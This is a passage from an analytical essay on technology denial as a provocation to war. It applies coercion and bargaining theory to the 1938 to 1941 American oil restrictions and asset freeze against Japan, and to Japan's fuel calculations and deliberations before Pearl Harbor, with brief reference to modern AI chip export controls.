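# Technology denial as provocation, from the 1941 oil embargo to AI chip controls

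## What technology denial is and how its targets can respond

Technology denial means withholding goods, machines or know-how from a rival to limit its power, whether or not it comes with a demand. The United States did this when it stopped selling oil to Japan in 1941. From 1949 to 1994, Washington and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and the United States now limits China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Oil in 1941 and advanced chips today are strategic inputs, meaning things a state needs for military or economic power and cannot quickly replace.

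The targets of these measures responded differently. Japan went to war, the Soviet Union smuggled and spied, and China has stockpiled, evaded the controls and worked on its own chips. Their responses depended partly on which goods were denied and partly on what each government could still expect to gain by keeping the peace.

### Denial, compellence and ordinary sanctions

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for threats meant to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much the target must give up. Both need an assurance that the pressure will end if the target complies.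 That assurance is hard to give in compellence, because a state that demands a retreat of one mile has to convince the other side that it will not then demand a second.

Denial can serve either purpose, and it can also work without the target's cooperation. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) distinguishes coercion, which works only if the target decides to give way, from what Schelling called brute force, which works whatever the target decides. Schelling's examples of brute force include denying access. A state that cannot obtain a chip cannot use it, whether or not its government accepts the sender's demands. That is much of denial's appeal, because compellence often fails. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies in which it succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Denial is only loosely comparable to brute force, though, because a state that has lost a supplier still has an army it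 can use, while a state whose army has been defeated has few options left.

Ordinary economic sanctions work through general hardship. The sender closes markets or stops luxury imports, hoping the target will find its policy too expensive. Kustra, in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, models a target that divides its income between consumer goods and the resources its offending policy requires, such as fissile material for a bomb. Raising the price of those resources always makes the target pursue the policy less. Raising the price of consumer goods can have the same effect or backfire, since a ruler who can no longer afford fine wine may spend the money on the bomb instead. In theory, this favors denial over broader sanctions, but the model does not address the danger of escalation, because the target can only change its spending and cannot seize the resources from a neighbor.

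A single measure often mixes these aims. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom and the China controls, quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities. The costs might end if the adversary changed course, but it has no reason to expect the same of a plan to degrade its forces.

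The American measures of 1941 were even harder to interpret. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, argues that Washington meant them to deter a Japanese advance into Southeast Asia. But Washington would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China, which is compellence. Japan's leaders saw a choice between economic suffocation and surrendering their empire.

### Six responses

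A target can comply, accept the loss, evade the controls, start a crash program, answer with counter-denial, or attack. It can try several of these at once.

Compliance is most likely when the demand is small and specific. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and refused to leave. President Truman stopped supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Schelling uses this as an example of pressure too mild to provoke a violent response, since cutting off supplies hurts nobody on the first day and leaves the next move to the other side. But France was an ally that depended completely on American supplies, and it had to give up only a strip of frontier.

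A rival has more to fear from conceding, because a concession that strengthens the sender also weakens the target in their next dispute. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, models targets that weigh these future disputes as well as the immediate cost of sanctions. Sometimes the target cannot comply, because the denial measure carries no demand. Kustra reports that senders imposed sanctions without a prior threat in 34 percent of the cases in one large dataset.

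Accepting the loss means running down stocks, making do with older equipment and settling for a weaker position. Evasion means getting the same goods through smugglers, third countries or spies. The Soviet Union used all three under CoCom, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that it still fell behind because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained.

A crash program is a state-backed effort to produce the denied input at home quickly and at far above normal cost. It depends on the same ability to absorb, and it can begin before a cutoff. With satellites, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the mere possibility of denial led allies as well as rivals to build alternatives, because assurances of access are never fully credible.

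Counter-denial lets a target retaliate without going to war, by cutting the sender off from something it needs. It works best from a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can shut others out. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), coercion is not worthwhile when the target stands to lose no more than the coercer, and a target gains leverage from exports that the coercer would struggle to replace.

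The remaining option is force. A state may fight to seize the input or launch a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker, or its rival stronger, later.

### When attack becomes the best choice

A simple rule covers the decision. Attack is attractive only if

(chance of winning now × value of the stake) − cost of war

exceeds the value of every other option, including waiting. A government may therefore choose a war it will probably lose, if everything else looks worse.

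Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose two parties dispute $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Because war always destroys something, a bargain that both sides prefer should normally exist, and the puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach it.

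This example uses invented numbers for a government that is about to lose a strategic input. The stake is worth 10 a year, and the government values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 100. Losses from war would be 30 and the chance of winning is even, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. Peace with trade is worth 40, so the government keeps the peace.

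Then the supply stops. Stocks will last a year, after which the chance of winning drops to 35 percent and an attack will be worth only 35 − 30 = 5. From then on, the sender has to leave the target no more than 5, because the target could get no more by fighting. Even if the target enjoys the entire stake during the remaining year, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, while attacking now is still worth 20. Attacking is the better choice because the cutoff has reduced the value of peace, even though war is no less damaging and no easier to win than before.

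| Option | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Cutoff with a believable exit | Cutoff with a timely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trading | 40 | – | – | – |
| Comply | – | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Accept the loss and wait | – | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Evade | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Crash program | – | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Counter-denial | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Attack | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If attacking is worth 20 to the target, it does better by complying with terms worth 30, or by running a crash program that delivers before its stocks run out. Uncertainty makes both alternatives less attractive. Suppose the terms are worth 30 if the sender keeps its word but only 5 if it comes back with new demands. Complying then beats attacking only if the target believes there is more than a 60 percent chance that the sender will keep its word. A crash program worth 30 if it succeeds and 5 if it fails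 likewise needs more than a 60 percent chance of success.

Fearon gives a general condition for this kind of war: δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year relative to this one, and c is the damage war does to the target, counted in years of the stake. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.085 and the right side is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so the target fights. In Fearon's account, it fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no later attack. A promise by the stronger side not to exploit its gains would solve the problem, but no outside authority can enforce one. With denial, the sender is causing the target's decline and could reverse it by resuming supply, but it could also stop supply again the year after.

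*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. A state close to a decisive strategic advantage may face preventive conflict if it cannot convince its rival that it would respect the rival's sovereignty after gaining that advantage. Part of the problem is that only the leading state knows whether it intends restraint.

A target need not be in decline to choose war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) models a strong state that can restrict a weaker one's access to resources or take part of its output. The weaker state expects this and invests too little. War comes when the output lost to underinvestment exceeds the two sides' combined cost of fighting, which can happen even while the weaker state is rising. The risk is smaller if the weaker state has a sphere of influence to draw on, or if institutions such as the World Trade Organization make it harder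 to single out one country.

Timing also matters, because a target has less to lose from war once its trade has been cut off. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, estimate this effect for Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In their model, this reduced Ukraine's prospective wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points, because Ukraine had less reason to make concessions. They also find that a credible threat in 2021 to impose the 2024 sanctions package could have deterred the 2022 invasion. The mechanism applies to technology denial better than the numbers do, because the simulation assumes that the risk of war in 1995 was zero and because Ukraine cut its own purchases rather than being refused supplies.

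A target can also stay at peace even when severe denial leaves it much worse off. If the stake is worth 100 and the target has an even chance of winning, a war that does it more than 50 in damage has a negative expected value, however bad the alternatives are, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

### Which inputs make a cutoff dangerous

How much a cutoff lowers the value of waiting depends first on whether the input is used up or durable. A fleet stops when its oil runs out, but a chip works for years, so a ban on new chips slows the growth of a rival's computing power without disabling the chips it already owns. The difference is smaller for durable machines that need foreign parts. Iran fought its war with Iraq in the 1980s with Western equipment that it could no longer maintain properly. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* reports that only 12 of Iran's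 500 helicopters still worked at the end of the war, though combat must account for some of the losses.

A target is vulnerable if its stockpile runs out before it can replace the denied input. If the stockpile lasts two years and a substitute takes five, the target is weak for three years, a gap that a five-year stockpile would eliminate. When the input is something an army uses up, the shrinking stockpile also creates a deadline, because the government must decide on war while it still has the means to fight one. Japan faced such a deadline after the embargo cut off about 80 percent of its oil.

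It also matters whether an attacker could seize the input intact. Japan could replace American oil by conquering the Dutch East Indies and taking the oil there. Know-how is harder to capture. Soldiers can occupy a chip plant, but its machines need upkeep from the companies that built them. American officials have negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict servicing in China by two such companies, Tokyo Electron and ASML. An attacker that could not run the plant might still gain by depriving its rival of it.

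### What "provoked" means

A cutoff provoked a response if the target would not have acted that way, or as soon, without it. This definition concerns cause and does not assign blame. Jeffrey Record, for example, concludes that the 1941 oil embargo provoked Japan, even though he calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the Pacific War.

On July 2, 1941, before the oil embargo, Japan's leaders approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo therefore cannot have provoked that decision, although it may have made them feel they had to start the war soon rather than merely risk it. But earlier American sanctions were already hurting Japan, and Japan's leaders feared worse. Leaders act on their trade expectations, their beliefs about future access to goods and markets, so an expected cutoff can provoke them before it happens.

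Denial can also look better when compared with what would have happened without it. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) shows that sanctions can smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. Sanctions may therefore have worked even if the sender ends up weaker than when it began, because without them it might have faced a larger loss or a war. In the paper's model, the effect depends on how severe the sanctions are. As Peace Science Digest summarizes it, moderate sanctions lower the risk of war, weak ones fail to change the military balance, and very harsh ones can push the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take hold.

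## How American licensing became a full oil cutoff, 1938 to August 1941

American restrictions on trade with Japan grew from a request to private companies in 1938 to a complete stop to oil shipments in August 1941. Washington never announced a full oil embargo, and for most of those three years it avoided one because officials expected it to start a war. The oil stopped when Japan could no longer get permission to spend its own dollars. Historians still disagree about whether President Roosevelt wanted this.

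### Japan's search for self-sufficiency

Japan was trying to escape its dependence on foreign supplies long before anyone cut them off. The historian Michael Barnhart, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, traces the effort to the Japanese army's studies of the First World War. The army had copied Germany's and wanted to know why Germany had lost. It concluded that German soldiers had fought better than anyone, but that the German economy depended on imports that the British navy blocked. Japan was even more exposed. Its main exports in 1920 were silk and salmon, and it imported about 90 percent of its petroleum, mostly from the United States, which the Japanese navy considered its main enemy.

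The army's solution was to industrialize and to conquer territory that had the missing materials. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, officers used it to test the military-run economy they wanted at home. Within the army, what Barnhart calls the Total War Faction wanted to build up industry and avoid fighting China and the Soviet Union, while the Imperial Way Faction cared little for economics and wanted to attack the Soviet Union soon. Barnhart blames Imperial Way hotheads for the clash that began full-scale war with China in 1937. That war used up the resources the army had set out to secure.

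The League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935 gave Japan another reason to worry. Nicholas Mulder, a historian of sanctions interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, says the Japanese army and navy then built competing plants in Manchuria and Korea to turn coal into oil, using a German process that consumed enormous amounts of energy and did not produce enough fuel. When war broke out in Europe, Britain reserved its empire's raw materials for itself, and Japan had to rely even more on American oil and scrap metal.

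Estimates of that reliance vary with what they count. *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (Jaeik Ahn, 2024) cites two estimates for 1938. Edward Miller, a historian of the financial campaign against Japan, calculates that American oil met 73 percent of Japan's total demand. The Japanese scholar Satoshi Iwama puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at 71 percent.

### Partial embargoes, 1938 to 1940

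In the summer of 1938, Roosevelt called on American companies to stop certain sales to Japan voluntarily, which he called a "moral embargo". He avoided a compulsory embargo because the Neutrality Acts would have required him to cut off arms to both Japan and China if he recognized that they were at war, and he wanted China to keep receiving them. In December 1939 the State Department extended the policy to know-how, asking oil companies to withhold plans, plants and manufacturing rights for aviation gasoline. Phillips and Universal Oil canceled their contracts with Japan, according to Ahn, but the war in China continued.

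The next obstacle was a 1911 commercial treaty that protected Japanese trade from discrimination. In July 1939 Washington gave the required six months' notice to end it, and the treaty lapsed in January 1940. The United States could then restrict trade whenever it chose, though the lapse itself stopped no shipments. Japan responded by stockpiling oil. According to Ahn, the government brought purchases forward and exceeded its own import limits, acquiring an additional 1.37 million kiloliters (about 8.6 million barrels) by February 1941.

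The Export Control Act of July 1940 gave Roosevelt the power to withhold goods needed for national defense. Barnhart says wartime export controls were originally meant to keep strategic goods from Germany and save them for Britain and France. But Japan had fewer alternatives, so it suffered more. A ban on optical-quality quartz, for example, was a minor problem for Germany and a serious one for Japan.

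On July 19, 1940, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau proposed that the United States stop all oil shipments to Japan and that Britain destroy the oil wells of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, so that Japan could not turn to them for replacement oil. Sumner Welles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, objected that this could drive Japan to war with Britain. From July 26, Roosevelt instead required exporters to get a license for aviation gasoline rated at 87 octane or above and for the lead additive that raises octane. The historian Jonathan Utley argues that officials picked 87 to protect supplies of the 100-octane fuel American aircraft used while leaving Japan enough fuel to avoid a crisis.

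Japan got around the limit easily. It bought fuel just below the threshold, and American officials found that it was also importing high-octane fuel mixed into ordinary gasoline and separating it at home. An October 1940 entry in the index of Morgenthau's diaries records a report confirming that Japan was obtaining American materials that could be made into aviation gasoline. The partial control had encouraged Japan to buy more, because everyone expected it to tighten. Figures that Ahn reproduces show Japan's imports of aviation gasoline from all countries rising from 70,000 kiloliters in 1939 to 230,000 in 1940, while its total oil imports rose by about a fifth.

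In September 1940, after Germany had defeated France, Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, a French colony through which supplies reached China. Within days Washington announced a ban on exports of scrap iron and steel to all countries outside the Western Hemisphere except Britain. Mulder considers the metal restrictions of 1940 the first American sanctions aimed openly at Japan, and says Roosevelt meant them to limit Japan's ability to sustain the war in China. On September 27 Japan signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. The scrap ban did not prevent the alliance, and it probably did not cause it either, since negotiations were already under way.

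Japan also looked for oil elsewhere, asking the Dutch East Indies for preferential access. Mulder estimates that an agreement might have given Japan as much as 60 percent of the colony's output, enough for Japan's basic needs. But the wider trade negotiations failed because Japan demanded too much.

### The argument for stopping everything

By the spring of 1941, American officials knew that their limits on aviation fuel were not working. Two government studies, one by naval intelligence in March and one by the export control agency in April, concluded that Japan could refine its own aviation gasoline and that only a ban on all oil, with allied help, would hurt it. They estimated that Japan had stored enough oil for about two years of war and predicted that if imports stopped, its only choice would be to seize the Dutch East Indies.

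Some officials therefore favored reducing sales without ending them. In April Charles Yost of the State Department drew up a program to hold diesel exports to "usual pre-war quantities" and treat gasoline the same way. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes wanted to end oil sales completely. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, Ickes argued that Japan would now turn toward Siberia and would not attack southward if it lost American oil. Roosevelt rejected the idea.

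American officials separately targeted Japan's dollar holdings. According to an online history by Vandenbroeck, the Bank of Japan secretly built up $160 million in New York between 1938 and the summer of 1940, enough to buy American oil for three years. Bank examiners discovered the deposits in August 1940, and in the first half of 1941 Japan hurried to withdraw them. The discovery shifted Washington's attention from embargoing particular goods to freezing dollars, and officials drafted a freeze order in March 1941, four months before they used it.

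### How the freeze stopped the oil

In late July 1941, France accepted Japan's terms for occupying southern Indochina, which offered bases within reach of Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. In a July 23 message reproduced by ibiblio, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, defended the occupation as "absolutely essential" for national security and economic safety.

Roosevelt's cabinet had already agreed on July 18 to freeze Japanese assets, limit the quantity of oil exports and lower the octane threshold. At that meeting Ickes again called for an end to oil exports, and Roosevelt replied that this could lead Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies and spread war across the Pacific. On July 24 Roosevelt told the cabinet that he did not want to strangle Japan yet, but wanted a rope around its neck, ready to tighten.

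The same day, Roosevelt reminded Nomura that the United States had let oil go to Japan for more than two years, according to a memorandum by Welles (1941). He also offered to seek an international agreement making Indochina neutral if Japan withdrew. The Japanese government had read newspaper reports of a possible freeze. It warned in a message to Washington, preserved by ibiblio (1941), that a freeze would damage life in Japan and might force the country to respond.

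The order Roosevelt issued on July 26 put all financial dealings and trade involving Japanese interests under government control (White House, 1941). A Japanese oil buyer now needed two permits: an export license for the oil and a license to release frozen dollars to pay for it. Only the Foreign Funds Control Committee, which had one member each from the State, Treasury and Justice Departments, could approve the release. Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson represented the State Department, and Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes him as the member most concerned with the strategic effects of releasing money.

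On July 29 Acheson told the committee that Welles thought it best to take no action on Japanese applications for the next week. Leaving an application unanswered had the same effect as refusing it, but gave Japan no decision to appeal.

The pause might have been temporary. On July 30 George Luthringer, a State Department economist, gave Acheson a timetable under which all trade would stop for two weeks while officials watched Japan's reaction and coordinated with other governments. For the next two months, the United States would buy Japanese silk and sell Japan oil of equal value, up to the average quantities of 1935 and 1936. If relations improved, a formal agreement on limited trade could follow.

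In his July 31 letter to Roosevelt, Welles recommended the same quantity limits but did not say how Japan would pay. He advised the president to allow no imports of Japanese silk and to stop buying Japanese gold, which left Japan few ways to earn new dollars. He also told Roosevelt that the committee was holding export applications and would continue to hold those for oil, granting licenses later in line with the new limits. Roosevelt approved the letter with the note "SW OK. FDR".

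A telegram from Welles (1941) to customs collectors canceled existing oil export licenses for Japan and most other countries at midnight on August 1. On August 7 the Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure that exempted oil with an export license from automatic refusal, but it was considering whether to make Japan spend any dollars outside the freeze before using its blocked accounts. On August 11 the State Department told customs in Los Angeles that it had authorized some petroleum exports to Japan under new licenses, provided the Treasury licensed the payment. By August 16, according to a report by Acheson that Ahn cites, Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million of oil and held export licenses for $180,000 of it, but the committee had not released the money for any of it.

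The freeze also affected Japan's purchases from other countries. The committee set aside applications to use Japanese accounts in the United States to pay for Latin American exports. But it could release money when officials wanted. When the Japanese liner *Tatuta Maru* needed a bond to leave San Francisco, Welles asked the Treasury, through Acheson, to provide blocked funds, according to a State Department memorandum.

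Japan tried to trade without dollars. In August a Japanese diplomat, Sadao Iguchi, offered to release about 13,000 tons of American-owned cargo held in Japan, including sugar, copra and chrome ore, in return for goods that Japanese buyers had already paid for. Iguchi believed these included oil. Acheson recorded that he had no authority to accept the proposal even in principle, and would put it to the secretary of state once he had the facts. Japan also proposed a $60 million barter of silk for oil, which the United States rejected on September 15, according to Vandenbroeck. The barter would not have required releasing frozen dollars, and it resembled the second stage of Luthringer's timetable. But Welles had told Roosevelt that the military needed no more silk, so Japan's most valuable export gave it little leverage.

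The cutoff also needed British and Dutch help, since Japan might otherwise replace American oil with oil from their territories. On August 6 the chancellor told Parliament that the British Treasury was granting licenses only "in special cases" (Hansard 1941). On August 4 Acheson told Dutch colonial representatives that they could decide which shipments to allow, and that if they refused an export license, Washington would refuse to license the payment. They wanted to discuss the political consequences first, which Ahn interprets as a request for American protection. The Dutch stopped shipments anyway, and in late September the State Department formally asked both governments to continue the joint embargo.

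### What Roosevelt intended

Ahn describes two older interpretations that treat the full cutoff as contrary to Roosevelt's wishes. Irvine Anderson, writing in 1975, blames bureaucratic confusion. In his account, Roosevelt decided to keep selling some oil, but the new financial controls prevented officials from doing so. Utley agrees about what Roosevelt wanted but says Acheson imposed an embargo on his own authority. Mulder, too, says Acheson and Morgenthau tightened the sanctions on their own initiative while Roosevelt was away meeting Winston Churchill in August.

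There is good evidence that Roosevelt did not at first intend a permanent embargo. He warned the cabinet on July 18 that one could mean war, and he approved limits that would have allowed some sales. The export licenses issued in August are hard to explain if the whole government had already decided to sell nothing. Acheson was unusually confident that pressure was safe. Record quotes him as saying before Pearl Harbor that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster.

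Miller takes the opposite view in his 2007 book, *Bankrupting the Enemy*, presenting the freeze as a deliberate financial siege. According to one estimate on World News Research, based on an American wartime study of Japan's postwar economy, a freeze lasting several years might have reduced Japanese living standards to those of India or China. The hidden deposits and the order drafted in March support Miller's view, since they show that officials had prepared to cut off Japan's entire ability to pay. The repeated rejection of workarounds also supports it. But these preparations do not show that Roosevelt had decided to use the freeze fully, and in July he still wanted to be able to vary the pressure.

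Ahn argues that Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull tacitly approved a gradual move to a complete cutoff. According to a Treasury official's notes of the July 24 cabinet meeting, Roosevelt did not want to exempt oil from the freeze and expected policy to change from day to day without new orders. Welles said the committee would make those daily decisions. Acheson was therefore using authority that the cabinet had knowingly given him. The July 31 letter also counts against Utley's and Mulder's accounts, because it shows that Roosevelt knew about the hold on oil applications before he left to meet Churchill.

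Officials had also become less afraid of an immediate attack. In a memorandum that Hull saw, Ruth Bacon of the State Department's Far Eastern division concluded that the German invasion of the Soviet Union made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by moving against the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt had rejected much the same argument from Ickes in June. On August 8, Japan proposed a meeting between Roosevelt and its prime minister. Ahn suggests that the proposal persuaded Washington the pressure was working without provoking war, though that is an inference about what American leaders thought.

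Their later conduct is stronger evidence. On August 9 Welles told a senior British diplomat that the United States should not relax its economic measures at all, even while it prolonged talks to delay a war. On August 28 Nomura complained to Roosevelt, with Hull present, that oil shipments had stopped. Roosevelt answered that Japan could still buy oil within its quota, but neither he nor Hull then did anything to make that possible.

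Most likely, Roosevelt approved a temporary hold, learned that it had become a full cutoff and let it stand. No known order from him made the cutoff permanent, but he must have been aware of it after August 28.

The policy was hard to understand from outside. On August 4 the Nelson Evening Mail (1941), a New Zealand newspaper, printed the headline "No Oil for Japan" above a report that correctly described licensed sales at prewar levels. Japanese officials could see that they were getting no oil under the quota, but they could not tell whether the cause was delay, a bargaining tactic or a settled decision.

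## Why Japan chose war over compliance, August to December 1941

When American oil stopped in August 1941, Japan had no plan for fighting the United States, Britain and the Netherlands at the same time. By December it had one and was ready to carry it out. In the months between, its leaders calculated how long their fuel would last and considered withdrawing from China, making oil from coal, or waiting. They knew Japan could not conquer the United States, but most came to think every alternative to war was worse.

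Ministers and the heads of the army and navy staffs settled policy in liaison conferences. The emperor then formally approved the most important decisions at imperial conferences, where he almost always stayed silent.

### How long the oil would last

On October 30 Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Cabinet Planning Board, gave a liaison conference the estimates behind the final decision. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar history written from the Japanese military's point of view, reproduces them. The figures Suzuki presented to the imperial conference of November 5 were not available for that history, but the conference based its policy on the October estimates.

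Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil stored at home, and the navy had more at its forward bases. Suzuki assumed that war would begin in early December and that Japan would have to capture the oil fields to the south, mainly those in the Dutch East Indies, within four or five months. The table gives his expected yields and year-end stocks in millions of tons, and the other two columns follow by subtraction. In the first year, for example, Japan would use 8.4 + 0.85 − 2.55 = 6.7 million tons.

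| Year of war | Captured oil | Use | Left at year's end | Left without captured oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 | Nothing after four months |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 | – |

Without the captured oil, Japan would have run out about 16 months into the war, in the spring of 1943. The fleet would have had to stop major operations earlier to keep a reserve. Even with the captured oil, stocks would fall to 150,000 tons at the end of the second year, enough for 11 days. If the southern fields had produced 6 percent less than planned that year, Japan would have had no oil left.

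The same figures made delay look dangerous. Suzuki calculated that if Japan put off the war until March 1942, it would run short of oil by the middle of the second year of fighting. At about 5 million tons a year, Japan would use 1.7 million tons in the four extra months, 11 times the margin in his December plan. Aviation fuel was less urgent, because the army and navy expected to have 1.11 million tons on December 1, enough for two to three years.

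Staying at peace under the embargo would have delayed Japan's oil shortage by only a few months. In June 1941 a Dutch source told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that Japan was using about 5 million tons of crude oil and 940,000 tons of gasoline a year, according to *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024). At that rate, 8.4 million tons would last 20 months, or 17 if the gasoline is counted separately from the crude. Record similarly estimates that Japan had enough for 18 to 24 months of normal use. He quotes General Hideki Tojo, who had become prime minister in October, warning in November that the military would have no oil in two years and that "ships will stop moving."

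In September, Suzuki had given a much earlier date, warning in his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even under strict civilian rationing. He was probably leaving out oil that the armed forces already held. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated July 29, excluded those stocks and gave Japan two and a half months of ordinary gasoline and six weeks of heavy oil. If Suzuki did the same, the civilian economy would have failed by mid-1942, but the fleet could have kept going longer.

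Suzuki's plan also depended on bringing the oil home by sea. Planners expected to lose 800,000 to 1 million tons of shipping a year, but actual losses were higher. Japan's oil imports peaked in early 1943, fell by about half within a year and had stopped by early 1945, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 18 Overview*, which summarizes part of Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry.

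### Nagano's warning on September 6

The imperial conference of September 6 put a time limit on diplomacy. Japan would finish preparing for war by the end of October, and would decide to fight if the United States and Britain had not met its demands by early October, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a commentary by the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records. (The postwar Japanese histories give early October for the preparations as well.)

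*Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, an account written from the Japanese navy's standpoint, reproduces Japan's minimum demands. The United States and Britain were to stop aiding China, close the supply road through Burma, stop strengthening their forces in the Far East and resume trade with Japan. In return, Japan would promise not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbor except China, and to leave Indochina once there was what it considered a just peace in the region. Japan was therefore asking for oil while insisting on its freedom to continue the war in China, which had helped bring about the embargo.

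In the *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Admiral Osami Nagano explained why Japan could not negotiate indefinitely. He said that Japan's stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking every day, and that the United States was strengthening its forces so quickly that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them by the second half of 1942.

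Nagano thought Japan had a good chance of winning a decisive battle if the American and British fleets came west, especially with help from land-based aircraft, but he did not promise victory in the war. He expected the United States to fight on afterward, using its greater industrial power, and admitted that Japan could not subdue it by invasion or break its will to fight. The best Japan could do was to seize bases and resources at the start and make its position too strong to attack. After that, the outcome would depend on each nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

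Nagano said he was speaking only about what to do if diplomacy failed, and he urged the government to avoid war if it could. But he also insisted that Japan must not let itself be forced to fight later on much worse terms, which is the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

The cutoff caused only one of Nagano's two trends, the fall in Japan's oil stocks. In July 1940, a year before the freeze, Congress had passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized a 70 percent increase in American naval tonnage. Record reports that Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one in late 1941, and that Japanese planners correctly projected that the ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. If the United States had resumed oil sales, Japan's stocks would have stopped falling, but its navy would still have been shrinking relative to the American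 one.

The War and Navy ministries had also prepared answers to questions the emperor might ask, including how Japan would end the war. They thought an American surrender was almost impossible to expect, and hoped instead that early Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain would change American public opinion. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, was more pessimistic. In 1940 he had told Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

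### Why Japan refused to leave China

Compliance would have been the surest way to get oil. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China and Indochina, and Japan could have withdrawn them on its own. In early September, Nomura reported from Washington that the two sides had nearly settled two of their three main disagreements, and that the most important remaining one was the stationing of troops in China. Britain's ambassador in Tokyo, Robert Craigie, also thought a deal was possible. He cabled London in early October that the Americans were deliberately delaying and that it would be foolish to miss the chance.

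On September 24 Nagano and the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, asked the government to choose between war and peace by October 15. They wanted to start the southern campaign by mid-November so they could finish most of it by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union then attacked in the north.

On October 12 Konoe met four of his ministers at his home. He and his foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, believed that an agreement was still possible if Japan compromised on the troops. Tojo, then war minister, saw no prospect of an agreement and refused to compromise, as JACAR recounts from army records. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, would not say whether Japan should fight. He left the choice to Konoe but warned that choosing to negotiate would mean giving up war preparations for years.

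Oikawa's silence mattered because the army saw war with the United States as the navy's business. As Record explains, army leaders saw no reason to reconsider unless the navy said plainly that it could not win. Senior naval officers knew more about the United States than army leaders did, and many had served there or in Britain, but the navy would not say this. Konoe's cabinet resigned on October 16, and Tojo succeeded him two days later.

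Army leaders refused to withdraw from China partly because withdrawal would have meant admitting that their soldiers had fought for nothing. By the end of 1941 the war there had killed 180,000 Japanese soldiers and wounded 425,000. The leaders also believed that China was essential to Japan's standing as a great power. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, argued at the last imperial conference that accepting the American terms would undo everything Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894.

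Japan's leaders also doubted that concessions would end the pressure. In the answers prepared for the September conference, officials predicted that the United States would demand more and more once its military position had improved. This was Schelling's problem of assurance, and Japan would have been weaker when a second cutoff came. Its leaders had wanted an empire largely to escape dependence on American supplies, and giving up territory to regain those supplies would have deepened that dependence. Their fear was reasonable, but it was also convenient for officers who did not want to leave China under any terms.

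### Oil from coal

In the autumn of 1941, officials also considered whether Japan could replace imported fuel by expanding the synthetic fuel program it had started in 1937. On October 30, Suzuki told the liaison conference that the industry could not yet produce the various liquid fuels in any appreciable quantity. At the imperial conference on November 5, he said it was next to impossible to maintain Japan's position by increasing the output of synthetic oil and other goods.

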